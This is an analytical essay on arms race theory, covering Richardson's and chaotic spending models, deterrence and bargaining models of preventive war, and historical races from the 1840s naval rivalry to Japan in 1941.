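Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. Smith explains that this is weak evidence, because spending would also grow exponentially if arms industries and armed forces pushed up each country's budget for domestic reasons, or if both sides were responding to someone else.

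Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos theory and social science*, say that many later replications on other data made the model more reliable, but Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of equations whose coefficients stay the same over time. Smith is more convincing because he also shows how much the estimates depend on the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables included. A researcher can therefore try different combinations until one fits.

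India and Pakistan were the most promising case, with more evidence of a steady pattern of action and reaction in their military spending from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear. We would expect this if a new kind of weapon changed the coefficients, but a single case cannot rule out other causes.

Even a model that fits the spending data well would not show the rivals' motives. Faber and Koppelaar point out that two countries may raise their spending in response to each other because each wants to dominate, or because each wants only to avoid being dominated. The spending figures would look the same in both cases, but a settlement could satisfy two countries that want only to avoid being dominated.

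### Races that become unpredictable

In Richardson's equations, doubling the rival's arms always doubles the reaction to them. From the 1980s, several physicists tried non-linear models, in which reactions can weaken as spending approaches the limit of what a country can afford. The simplest example is a rule for the share s of available resources that a country spends on arms:

next year's s = 4c × s × (1 − s)

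When the constant c is 0.75 or less, the share settles at a single value. Between 0.75 and about 0.86 it alternates between two values, and above that the cycles become longer. Beyond about 0.89 it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon produce very different results, even though the rule is still exact. With c at 0.95, a country that starts at 20.0 per cent spends about 91 per cent after 15 years, while one that starts at 20.1 per cent spends about 21 per cent.

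The American physicist Alvin Saperstein linked two rules of this type in 1984, so that each country's spending depended on the other's, and suggested that wars break out when a race stops being predictable. He applied the model to the years before the Second World War, with France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other. Faber and Koppelaar found this test almost worthless, because Saperstein estimated each equation from only two observations. Ten of the twelve equations were in the steady range, while Soviet spending was chaotic in response to Germany and alternated in response to Italy. The model therefore classed Germany's races with Britain and France as predictable, yet those countries went to war in 1939. Saperstein also did not examine whether chaotic races lead to war more often than steady ones.

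Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, refined the model and found that chaos set in more abruptly and at lower values of the constant. They called instability "the really dangerous case" and did not accept that chaos means war, since spending can fluctuate unpredictably and still stay within limits.

Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI*, modelled something closer to a qualitative race. They simulated how the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to defend against ballistic missiles, would affect three kinds of weapon: long-range missiles, systems to shoot them down, and systems to attack those defences. Under most assumptions, the new defences prolonged the race in offensive missiles. The number of missiles fell only if each carried far fewer warheads than at the time, or if they became much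 less accurate. A much faster build-up of either offence or defence made the results unstable, which the two physicists interpreted as a move into chaos.

In a later model, from *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997), complicated behaviour appears only when neither country has an absolute advantage in both its arms and its ability to pay for them. If chaos led to war, well-matched rivals would be the ones at risk, the reverse of what Huntington expected. Hill (1992) used a chaotic model to suggest that war can come without runaway growth in arms. Both conclusions depend on a link between unpredictability and war that Saperstein had proposed but not tested.

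These models show that simple reactions can produce erratic races, but not that any real government has been near the point where this happens. Military spending figures contain errors and cover few years, so it is very hard to tell chaos from ordinary noise. Faber and Koppelaar add that there was no theory of why governments would behave this way, so a model that fit the data well would describe a race without explaining it.

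### Enough weapons to deter

Intriligator and Brito had earlier drawn the line differently, by asking whether each country had enough missiles to deter an attack, or enough to attack without suffering intolerable retaliation. The answer depends on the size of both stocks and concerns crisis stability rather than the growth of arms. They concluded that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war.

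Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that one missile can destroy one enemy missile, and that an attacker fires half of its force and keeps the rest. A government is firmly deterred if it expects at least 100 missiles in return, but might attack if it expects 20 or fewer. With 300 missiles each, 150 survive any attack, so both sides are deterred. With 30 each, only 15 survive, so either side might attack. Building up from 30 to 300 each therefore makes war less likely, and disarming back to 30 would reverse that. The two sides don't need equal numbers, but a large gap is dangerous, because a country with 300 missiles could leave a rival that had 160 with only 10.

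Hoag (1961), in *On Stability in Deterrent Races*, gave further reasons why larger forces can be safer. An attacker with many missiles may have to aim several at the same target, so each destroys less on average. Mistakes about the size of the enemy's force also matter less when both forces are large.

Hoag also showed why a government that prefers peace might attack when it could win outright. Suppose it thinks its enemy has a one in twenty chance of attacking in any year, which leaves about a three in five chance of peace over a decade. It values peace at 6, an overwhelming victory at 5 and a disastrous war at 1. Waiting is then worth about 4 on average, and attacking is worth 5. If the enemy guesses that the government is reasoning this way, it has a strong reason to strike first, so the government's estimate was far too low. This reasoning fails when large forces would survive an attack,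 because an overwhelming victory is then out of reach.

*Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that Intriligator and Brito's results depend on questionable assumptions about when governments would start or refrain from a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. It develops two sets of alternative models, and in most of them arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace. Disarming to moderate levels does not make war more likely, and may make it less so. Near-complete disarmament is necessarily hazardous only if security means being able to inflict painful retaliation. In one of the models, there may be no weapons stocks at which both sides can deter each other.

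In the invented example of North and South, each missile carries enough warheads to destroy five others, so an attacker with 300 missiles needs only 60 to wipe out a rival's 300. Increasing both stocks to 3,000 does not help, because the attacker still needs only a fifth of its missiles. Adding warheads to each missile is a qualitative change, and it removes the safe region altogether without either side adding a missile. The claim that more weapons bring safety therefore holds only while the weapons stay much the same.

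### Runaway races and dangerous resting places

Richardson interpreted arms growing towards infinity in his model as war. A critic replied that bankruptcy was a more natural interpretation. Diehl finds neither interpretation convincing, because no state has gone bankrupt from an arms race and the model doesn't include a level of arms at which war would start. In the historians he read, Richardson also found references to arms races before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. Shortt (2009), in *Arms Racing, Coercion and War*, observes that researchers have traditionally studied arms races and the decision to go to war separately, even though countries fight wars largely with weapons they accumulated in peacetime.

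Combining the two simplest examples shows that a stable race can leave more incentive to attack than an unstable one. If one unit of arms in Richardson's equations equals six single-warhead missiles, both countries in the stable race, with k and l at 0.3, level off at 30 missiles each, where either might gain by attacking. In the unstable race, with k and l at 0.6, they pass 40 missiles each after about five years and 200 after about 15. From then on both can deter an attack, but their stocks and costs keep rising.

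## Which theories make stability depend on a settled status quo?

Richardson's equations show when arms would level off, and models of missile forces show when an attack could succeed. Theories about the causes of war add possible reasons why a government would want to attack. They differ on whether rivals must accept the existing division of power and benefits for a race between them to be safe. Power transition theory comes closest to requiring this. In bargaining theory, a race is safe if power shifts slowly enough for the rivals to keep adjusting the division. In nuclear deterrence theory, it is safe if war would ruin both sides. The claim that only a settled status quo can stabilise a race is therefore hard to defend, although a narrower claim about what a rising state will demand later is more convincing.

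### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division always exists that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight anyway. Part of his answer is that they have reasons to bluff about their strength and resolve. The other part, which matters more for arms races, is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong.

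In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. In each period, which we can take to be a year, A chooses how to divide the disputed benefits, and B either accepts this or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. B values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, and a war would cost it c, measured in years of the total benefits. B does better by attacking now if

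δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that war would cost B two years of benefits, and that A's chance of winning is about to rise from 40 to 70 per cent. If the whole rise comes in one year, the left side of the inequality is 0.23 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. Attacking before the rise is worth 4 years of benefits to B, while peace is worth at most 1.9 years, even if A gives up all of the first year's benefits.

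If the same rise is spread evenly over six years, the left side is 0.005 in the first year and falls after that, so B never attacks. A can keep the peace by giving B 85 per cent of the benefits in the first year, falling to 60 per cent in the sixth. B accepts, although it knows it will get only 10 per cent a year from then on. This peace does not have a settled status quo in any ordinary sense, because the division of benefits changes every year.

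The threshold in this example is a rise of about 6.7 percentage points in the first year, but it depends heavily on how much B cares about the future. If δ is 0.99, a rise of half a percentage point is enough to cause war. A far-sighted government is more willing to attack in this model because a one-time loss looks small next to a permanent one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits. In his simplest case, power shifts once, both governments are very patient and the declining state makes the offers. It attacks if

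Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning. If war destroys 10 per cent of the benefits, the threshold is a shift of about 11 points. At 20 per cent it is 25 points, and at 50 per cent or more, no shift is large enough. Weapons that make war very destructive can therefore remove this reason for attacking altogether.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more oil would have given it considerable bargaining power.

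Powell finds the same mechanism behind first-strike advantages. A government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. If war destroys 20 per cent of the benefits, peaceful agreements break down once striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have started many wars by themselves. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had been living at peace with the same military technology. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

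### Weapons programmes that rivals cannot see clearly

In these models, power shifts for outside reasons such as economic growth. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a theory he developed with Alexandre Debs, in which governments choose whether to make the military investments that shift power. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from such choices. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace follows, because a state does not start a programme that it knows would provoke an attack. If the state can hide the programme, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone.

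The theory implies that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. This makes sense if the threat of an effective attack deters most states from arming, because most suspected states are then innocent. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Such mistaken wars are probably more likely in qualitative races than in quantitative ones, because a laboratory is easier to hide than a fleet.

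Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that tries to build nuclear weapons while a rival sees its progress only imperfectly. If the two have no deal, the rival attacks only once success seems imminent. Because chance affects both when the programme advances and when the rival finds out, the result can be an unexpected bomb, a crisis over suspected progress, or a mistaken preventive war. Bas and Coe predict no war once the state has the weapon, because the two sides can again find terms that both prefer to fighting.

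The danger in this model is therefore greatest shortly before the new capability arrives. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar argument about a state close to developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Bas and Coe find that deals to halt a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to offer the state more, and breaking it leads to immediate conflict, whereas an early deal is enforced by sanctions. A state that expects the better late offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme, so a race may be hard to stop before it becomes dangerous.

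### When equal power is dangerous

A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, a dominant state leads the international order and a rising challenger may overtake it. War becomes possible when the two are nearly equal in power, because both can reasonably expect to win. It becomes likely only if the challenger is also dissatisfied with the order. A satisfied challenger can overtake the dominant state peacefully.

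In 1996 Suzanne Werner and Kugler applied the theory to military build-ups. On this view, a build-up is most worrying when the challenger is dissatisfied, close to parity and arming unusually fast. Huntington, by contrast, expected rough parity to calm a rivalry.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Huntington assumed that rivals' grievances were about equal, while power transition theory is about a contented leader and a resentful challenger. The difference matters in Powell's model, which defines a state as dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than from the status quo. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from a war. Both are satisfied if they hold half the benefits each, but if one holds 80 per cent and the other 20, the second expects to gain by fighting.

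Now suppose that the state with 80 per cent of the benefits also has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The two states would expect 64 and 16 per cent from a war, so both prefer the unequal division. The same division can therefore be settled or unsettled depending on the weapons. A new weapon that gave the weaker state an even chance of winning would unsettle it, even if neither government's wishes had changed.

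One criticism of power transition theory, which Kim and Morrow support, is that grievances should not build up. If everyone can foresee the shift in power, the rising state will press its demands as it grows, and the declining state will grant them. The challenger would have little left to fight over when it reached parity. Gradual concessions work in Fearon's example of a slow shift, but a sudden shift leaves no time for them.

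Concessions also fail if the challenger wants more than its rival will ever give. In that case, better information about the challenger's aims can make war more likely. Powell argues that this happened in 1939. Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and it was not willing to satisfy him.

### States that want only security

Jervis argued that arms races between states that arm only out of fear are mild when defence has the advantage and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state can then protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and they can see from its purchases that it does not plan to attack. Fixed fortifications, for example, are reassuring because they cannot be used to invade.

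If offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a peaceful state has to buy the same forces as an aggressor and may gain by using them first. Accepting the status quo is therefore not enough to prevent an intense race. The mixed cases are less dangerous. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, governments will be suspicious but have little reason to hurry. If offence has the advantage but the weapons differ visibly, a peaceful state gets some warning of an aggressor's plans.

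New weapons can be hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A missile shield can help defend a state against attack, but it would also give that state more reason to strike first if it could intercept the few missiles its rival had left after that strike.

"Offensive advantage" is also ambiguous. Fearon finds that it creates a commitment problem when it means that a state is more likely to win if it attacks. If it means that total victory and total defeat both become more likely, states that care mostly about survival may find war less attractive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* adds that once offence has the advantage, strengthening it further tends to make wars shorter and less total. Being the attacker then matters more than having a slightly larger army, so the warring states spend less on arms. This finding is about how long and how total wars are, and wars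 could still become more frequent.

Glaser judges an arms race by whether arming was each state's best available policy. For example, a state might have an expansionist neighbour that is building up its army. Matching the build-up would raise the chance of war from 5 to 10 per cent, but if the state did nothing, it would almost certainly lose a province. Arming may well be the rational choice, in which case the arms race was not a mistake even if war follows.

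If the neighbour instead wants only security, and fortifications would be enough to protect the state, the state might still buy tanks because its generals prefer them. The neighbour would buy tanks in response, and both would be less safe. Glaser calls such arming suboptimal rather than rational.

His distinction differs from the one between settled and unsettled rivalries, because arming against an expansionist rival is often rational and two contented states can still arm foolishly. To apply it, observers have to judge a decision by what the government could have known at the time, or every build-up that ended badly will look suboptimal.

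### Stability without acceptance

Deterrence by assured retaliation can work even if both sides dislike the status quo. Each side must have a secure second strike and believe that the other has one. Powell's definition of dissatisfaction helps to explain why this might be enough. If war would destroy 90 per cent of the benefits, even a state that was certain to win would fight only if it held less than 10 per cent of them. So a government can resent almost any division of the benefits and still have no reason to fight a full-scale war over it.

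This is crisis stability, and it applies only to wars that destructive. A state may still seize a small territory if it doubts its rival would risk ruin over it. Assured retaliation also leaves both sides free to keep spending on arms, as North and South did with their submarines.

That spending can become a reason for war. Powell describes a case in which power is not shifting and both sides can deter an attack, but deterrence is expensive. If the two states together must spend 12 per cent of their resources on it every year, and war would permanently destroy only 10 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight, because the winner would no longer need to arm. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that paying for deterrence indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship.

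A race can therefore level off, and so have race stability, even when the burden of arming is heavy enough to make war attractive. This is less likely when war would destroy most of what both sides have, because deterrence is then unlikely to be a greater burden than fighting.

In Fearon's model of arming, identical rivals may build up until neither could gain enough from a sudden further build-up to make an attack worthwhile. Or they may fight at the outset because reaching that level would cost too much. Peace is more likely if defence has the advantage and if the states place less value on taking territory. Stability thus depends partly on how ambitious the rivals are, but moderately ambitious rivals can still reach a stable level of arms.

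Huntington's dynamic equilibrium does not require both states to fully accept the status quo either. According to Huntington, an arms race reflects disagreement about the proper balance of power between two states. If stability required them to agree on that balance, no race could be stable until it was over. Two governments can disagree about the right ratio of warships while accepting their border, or agree on the ratio while both claim the same province, so anyone who says that a stable race needs a settled status quo has to specify whether they mean the military balance or the territorial one.

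### Does a race need a settled status quo?

The theories differ both in what they require and in the kind of stability they predict.

| Theory | Main requirement | What it would prevent | Must the rivals accept the status quo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining theory | Power shifts slowly relative to the cost of war | Preventive war | No, if the division can change with power |
| Power transition theory | The challenger is satisfied or far from parity | War over the international order | Yes, near parity |
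| Defensive realism | Defence has the advantage and looks different from offence | Intense races and pressure to strike first | Yes, but acceptance is not enough |
| Assured retaliation | Both sides can retaliate after an attack | A deliberate all-out attack | No |
| Dynamic equilibrium | Both sides make regular, expected increases | Sudden changes in relative strength | No |

If these theories are roughly right, accepting the status quo is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. Two rivals that resent it can still avoid war because both are too vulnerable to fight. Fear can push states into an expensive arms race even when both accept the status quo. And because weapons programmes can be hidden, a state can end up attacking a rival that was not arming.

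The narrower claim is that a settled status quo can remove the motive for preventive war even when power shifts quickly, but only if both sides expect the settlement to survive the shift. Fearon's model assumes that a rising state will take as much as it can get, so a declining state attacks because it expects worse terms later. If the declining state were sure that its rival would never ask for more, a shift in power would give it no such reason to attack. Norway, for example, does not consider war when Sweden buys a better fighter aircraft. It is hard to be sure that a settlement will last, however, because a new government may want different things from the one that made it.

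The strong claim can also easily become true by definition. If historians call a status quo settled because no war followed, no case can disprove the claim. Powell's definition of a satisfied state has the same problem if the only evidence of satisfaction is that the state stayed at peace. Some researchers on power transitions have treated unusually fast arming as a sign of dissatisfaction, but by that measure any fast arms race would show that the status quo was unsettled.

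A better measure would use evidence from before the outcome and leave out arms. Researchers could record whether each government claims the other's territory, whether it has signed a treaty recognising their border, and whether it supports groups trying to overthrow the other. Private government papers would also help, since leaders may hide their aims in public.

Nioutsikos notes that some researchers have used strategic rivalry as a proxy for the motives that turn mutual build-ups into arms races. He instead uses rivalry to divide each pair of states' history into periods with different baselines of military spending, then looks for mutual build-ups within each period. He leaves evidence of motives to later qualitative research. Rivalry alone is a coarse measure of motives, because two rivals may accept their border while competing for influence elsewhere. Identifying rivals by counting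 their past disputes would also bring back some of the circularity.

With such a measure, the strongest evidence against the strong claim would be long arms races without war in which one government openly rejected the status quo throughout. The superpowers are hard to use as a test case because they acquired secure second-strike forces within a few years of settling their main quarrel over Europe in 1963.

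## Did races in new weapons settle before 1945?

Several did, at least in the sense that the rivals stopped trying to outbuild each other. Britain and France ended a naval race in the 1860s, and Britain and Germany eased theirs after 1912, without formally settling their quarrels. But the competition between Britain and Germany then moved from ships to armies, and they went to war in 1914. This partly supports Huntington. New weapons often brought rivals closer in strength for a few years, but the richer side usually recovered its lead. Whether a race ended in war depended more on whether one side expected its position to get worse.

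### Steam and iron at sea

The naval race between Britain and France began in 1841, amid quarrels over Syria, Tahiti and Spain. At first they competed mainly in numbers, but Napoleon III, who came to power in 1848, pushed the French navy towards steam. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun battleship driven by a screw propeller. Britain had no equivalent until it launched the *Agamemnon* two years later.

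By Huntington's count, Britain had 73 sailing battleships to France's 45 in 1852. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships, and steam had made Britain's lead of 35 to 10 in sailing ships much less valuable. But by 1861 Britain had 53 steam battleships afloat to France's 35, roughly the old ratio of three to two.

By then France had moved on to ironclads. It launched its first in November 1859, and Britain followed 13 months later. In May 1861 France had 15 built or under construction, and Britain had seven. But most of France's lead was in unfinished ships. In February 1863 each navy had only four ironclads ready for action, although the French ships carried 146 guns and the British ships 116. By 1866 Britain had 19 ironclads to France's 13, and its ships had heavier guns. France stopped seriously trying to catch up, and for nearly 20 years the two navies stayed close to the old ratio,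 with fairly steady budgets.

These figures support Huntington's point that new technology helps the weaker side for a time, but they count against his broader claim that the two sides tend towards equality. With each new type of ship, both navies had to build up their numbers again, but Britain still had more industry, coal and iron than France. Within three to five years of each French success, the number of ships reflected those resources again.

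The race had therefore reached race stability by the end, but it had not been calm. Britain went through invasion panics in 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61, and the last two began within about a year of France launching a new type of warship. Between those two panics, the countries fought as allies in the Crimean War, which only interrupted the naval race. They never signed a treaty on the size of their fleets. The rivalry faded partly because France acquired a more dangerous rival. Stevenson (2016) explains in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that Napoleon III turned his attention back to the army in 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria.

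### A race missing from Huntington's list

Huntington does not include the land race that followed between France and Prussia among his thirteen, although new weapons played a large part in it. In 1843 Prussia had begun to issue the needle gun, a rifle loaded from the breech instead of the muzzle. It had learned to gather its army quickly by rail. After 1866 France issued a million chassepot rifles, which were better than the needle gun, and some early machine guns. Prussia kept its outdated rifle but bought steel breech-loading artillery from Krupp, and France failed to match that artillery.

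Each side therefore led in a different weapon, and in July 1870 both thought it was a good time to fight. Edmond Leboeuf, the French war minister, believed his reforms had made progress and feared the legislature would soon cut his budget. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, preferred to fight before France could modernise its weapons and increase its manpower. Otto von Bismarck, who led the Prussian government, provoked France into declaring war. Germany mobilised so quickly that its troops outnumbered the French two to one in the opening battles, and France lost the war.

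Huntington's argument depends on the follower copying new weapons quickly, but France took more than 20 years to answer the needle gun. Stevenson compares this race, of 1866–70, with the European land races of 1887–93 and 1910–14. He considers it the most qualitative of the three and the 1910–14 race the least, but both ended in war, while the 1887–93 race did not. If the 1866–70 race is added to Huntington's list, the apparent safety of qualitative races could arise by chance about one time in five, up from one in eight.

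### The Dreadnought and the danger zone

Germany began its naval challenge to Britain with shipbuilding laws in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, planned a fleet about two-thirds as strong as Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he hoped this fleet would pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. He knew Germany would first have to pass through a "danger zone", in which its fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to survive a British attack. He hoped to get through it by convincing Britain that Germany meant no harm.

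German leaders repeatedly feared that Britain was about to attack. In 1807 Britain had bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet, and some British officials now talked of "Copenhagening" the German one. Britain had a real opportunity to do so. German commanders complained that their ships, crewed mostly by short-service conscripts, were ready for war only four months a year. Even so, the British government never seriously considered attacking. It had little motive for a preventive attack, since it expected to stay ahead by building more ships.

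The Dreadnought initially helped Germany, as Huntington's theory would predict. By 1908 Germany had authorised 75 per cent as many Dreadnoughts as Britain, although it had less than half as many older battleships. Its combined strength in Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster, more lightly armoured ships with similar guns) peaked at 64 per cent of Britain's in 1911, just short of Tirpitz's target. When war began in 1914, Germany had 26 of these ships built or under construction, 58 per cent of Britain's 45. These figures are for ships at different stages of construction, but they suggest that, as in the 1860s, the weaker navy gained at first and then fell back.

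Matthew Seligmann's chapter in *Arms Races in International Politics*, edited by Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), gives good reason to doubt Huntington's suggestion that an even better German ship in 1909 would have denied Britain its lead. British yards could build warships faster and in greater numbers than anyone else's, so Admiral Fisher wanted every new class to surpass the last, a policy he called "plunging". Rivals' newest ships would be outclassed almost as soon as they were built, and Britain would always have a head start on the next type.

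The battleship *Queen Elizabeth*, built eight years after the *Dreadnought*, was almost 80 per cent heavier and cost about £3 million, compared with £1.8 million for the earlier ship. Tirpitz had planned to compete on the number of battleships and save money by building cheaper ships for use only in the North Sea. Bigger ships ruined this plan and forced Germany to dredge its shallow harbours. When Tirpitz asked informally in 1908 whether Britain would agree to limit the size of ships and guns, Fisher refused outright.

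Huntington's claim that new weapons do not normally raise military budgets also looks weaker over a longer period. Seligmann reports that British naval budgets rose by 32 per cent between 1904–05 and 1913–14, while German naval budgets rose by 105 per cent between 1905 and 1914. Some of this money bought more ships rather than better ones, but Seligmann attributes much of the increase to the cost of each new design.

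He may overstate how far ahead Britain was in quality. In June 1914 Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the navy, calculated that the 14 ships in Britain's last three building programmes could fire 215,000 pounds of shells at once. The four newest German ships could fire 55,120 pounds. Britain's total was almost four times as large, but the difference per ship was only about 11 per cent, so nearly all of the advantage came from having more ships. Admiral John Jellicoe compared the weights of British and German ships of similar age, and warned Churchill that it was dangerous to assume the British ships were even equal to the German ones.

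According to Huntington, relations improved after 1912 and even Tirpitz accepted a British lead of 16 to 10. But Seligmann notes that the German navy law of 1912 provided for 15,000 more men so that most of the fleet could be ready for war all year, although a shortage of engineers and other specialists delayed this. Talks on limiting the two fleets also failed that year. In 1913 Tirpitz wanted another law to speed up construction, but the chancellor and the treasury stopped him because the army now had priority. The naval race slackened mainly because Germany could not afford it, and its navy had not accepted the result.

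### Why war came two years later

Germany put the money it no longer spent on expanding its navy into a more dangerous arms race on land. Russia's army had been in poor condition since its defeat by Japan in 1905, but in 1910 Russia reorganised it so that it could mobilise faster. In the winter of 1911–12, after a confrontation with France and Britain over Morocco, Germany shifted its priority from battleships to soldiers, and it passed laws to expand its army in 1912 and 1913. France responded in 1913 by extending military service from two years to three, and Russia gave final approval to its "Great Programme" of army expansion in July 1914.

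Little of this involved new technology. *The arms race* (2012), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of War*, stresses that the quarter-century before the war saw more technological advances than any earlier period. But Stevenson points out that the armies had largely finished re-equipping with new rifles and field guns before this last race began. They were now competing mainly to train more men and mobilise them faster. Equipment probably took up less than a quarter of continental army budgets.

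German leaders believed that they were ahead in 1914 but would not be for long. The younger Moltke, the chief of staff, had told the chancellor that the army was in a relatively strong position. France had filled its ranks with new conscripts, which temporarily lowered the army's quality, and it lacked heavy artillery. But the French reforms would take effect by 1916, and by 1917–18 new railways would let Russia move its divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Germany would have found it hard to keep up, because it had paid for the 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that passed only with Socialist votes.

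Bargaining theory describes this kind of preventive motive, but the race also affected France and Russia. They had backed down in earlier crises, and by 1914 they felt strong enough to fight instead. Stevenson therefore considers the land race necessary to explain the war, especially its timing, but not sufficient. German leaders were still considering peaceful alternatives that spring, such as building more railways and fortresses.

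The naval race also contributed to the war, even though it had slackened. It was a major reason why the British government and public accepted war with Germany. 1914-1918-online adds that losing the race added to German leaders' panic about their country's place as a world power, which made them more willing to take risks in July 1914. A race can therefore level off and still make war more likely if the loser worries about its wider position.

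In the land race of 1887–93, Germany had a similar motive for war but did not act on it. France adopted a smokeless-powder rifle in 1886, Germany and Austria-Hungary followed in 1888, and Russia followed in 1891. The innovation therefore spread about as quickly as Huntington would have expected. All four countries also enlarged their armies. The elder Moltke, who feared that Germany's rivals would overtake it, called for a preventive war against Russia in 1887, as he had against France in 1875. Bismarck overruled him both times and argued that rearmament could keep the peace.

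France had built new border fortresses, and the German general staff doubted that it could win quickly against either enemy. Russia then turned towards Asia, while France reached the limit of what was politically possible. The race settled at a higher level of arms without a general agreement on the status quo, although Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed in 1897 to leave the Balkans and the Near East as they were. This arrangement broke down in the next decade, after Russia's defeat by Japan upset the balance and a new series of crises began.

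### Argentina and Chile

Argentina and Chile spent the 1890s arguing over their border and competing for leadership in South America. Both bought modern warships in Europe, so neither could expect a technical lead to last while the other could afford to match it. By the end of the decade, the strain on their budgets was severe and roughly equal. In 1899 their presidents agreed to restrict further spending on arms, but they did not settle the border dispute. It intensified again two years later, and both countries resumed their preparations for war.

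In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American representative that Chile must either use its arms or reduce them to the lowest safe level. The next year Chile and Argentina signed the Pactos de Mayo, which limited their navies on the basis of equivalent strength and sent their border dispute to arbitration. According to Huntington, the pacts also implied that Argentina would stay out of Pacific coast politics and Chile out of River Plate politics. The agreement held, and the two countries have not fought a war since.

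This is probably the best evidence before 1945 that a race settles when the rivals resolve their dispute. The two countries tried to limit arms twice in three years under similar financial pressure, and succeeded only when they also dealt with the border. But they were closer to exhaustion in 1902, which could explain why they accepted both the arbitration and the limits. The president's remark shows that the burden of arming could have led to war instead.

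The pacts did not end naval competition in the region either. *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* treats the three countries' naval build-ups as a single regional contest for prestige that lasted into the 1920s. Even if settling a dispute removed two countries' reason to fight each other, they could still have other reasons to buy battleships.

### The Washington Treaty

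After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were on the verge of a new race in capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The Washington Treaty of 1922 fixed their strength in these ships at a ratio of 5:5:3, with Japan lowest. It was part of a wider settlement that ended the alliance between Britain and Japan and resolved, at least temporarily, their disputes with the United States over China. Huntington saw the treaty as evidence that arms limits rarely work unless the rivals deal with their political disputes at the same time.

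Huntington also thought a narrow treaty was easier to agree on, especially if it covered a less important weapon. Many people, particularly in the United States, already believed the battleship was past its peak. Britain and the United States then spent most of the 1920s competing in cruisers, smaller warships whose numbers the 1922 treaty had not limited, until the London Treaty of 1930 restricted those too. This fits Huntington's view that treaties mostly redirect competition, but not his more specific prediction that limits on numbers push rivals towards better weapons. The editors of his essay classified the Anglo-American race after 1922 as quantitative. It still ended peacefully, and in the mid-1930s both countries faced more dangerous rivals.

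The limits on Japan lasted until 1934. By then, nationalists and militarists had gained control of the government and rejected the same ratio their predecessors had accepted. Both sides had seemed to regard the settlement as the status quo, but it lasted only as long as the governments that had accepted it.

### Closing windows in the 1930s

Germany also abandoned its treaty limits in the early 1930s. Air forces were replacing biplanes with faster monoplanes, and armies were building tank forces. Huntington thought that air power had by then replaced sea power as the decisive element in the balance between Britain and Germany. This helps explain why the two countries could agree in 1935 on the relative size of their navies, which they had failed to do before 1914. The agreement lasted until April 1939 and did not slow the race in aircraft.

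Hitler wanted Germany to gain a decisive lead while Britain and France stood still. Huntington blamed the war largely on their slow response, but History News Network dates their rearmament to 1935–36 and describes Europe as locked in an arms spiral by 1937. German economic and military advisers were telling Hitler that Germany could achieve security but not supremacy. In the summer of 1938, frustrated that he was losing the race, he threatened Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, hoped the Munich agreement would end the race by removing the grievances behind it, but all the major powers then sped up their arms programmes.

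The Munich agreement shows that a territorial settlement cannot stabilise a race if one side regards it only as a step towards further gains. It also complicates Huntington's advice to respond early, because by 1939 British and French rearmament was eroding Germany's lead, which gave Hitler a reason to fight soon. A faster response in 1934 might have been safer, because Germany was then too weak to fight a major war. The danger was greatest when Germany had become strong enough to attack and its rivals were catching up.

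Japan faced a similar problem in 1941. Huntington considered its attack on the United States partly preventive, because the American programme for a two-ocean navy was certain to end Japanese naval superiority in the western Pacific. The United States had also cut off oil exports to Japan that summer, so Japan's fuel reserves were shrinking. Both pressures made waiting look worse than attacking, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

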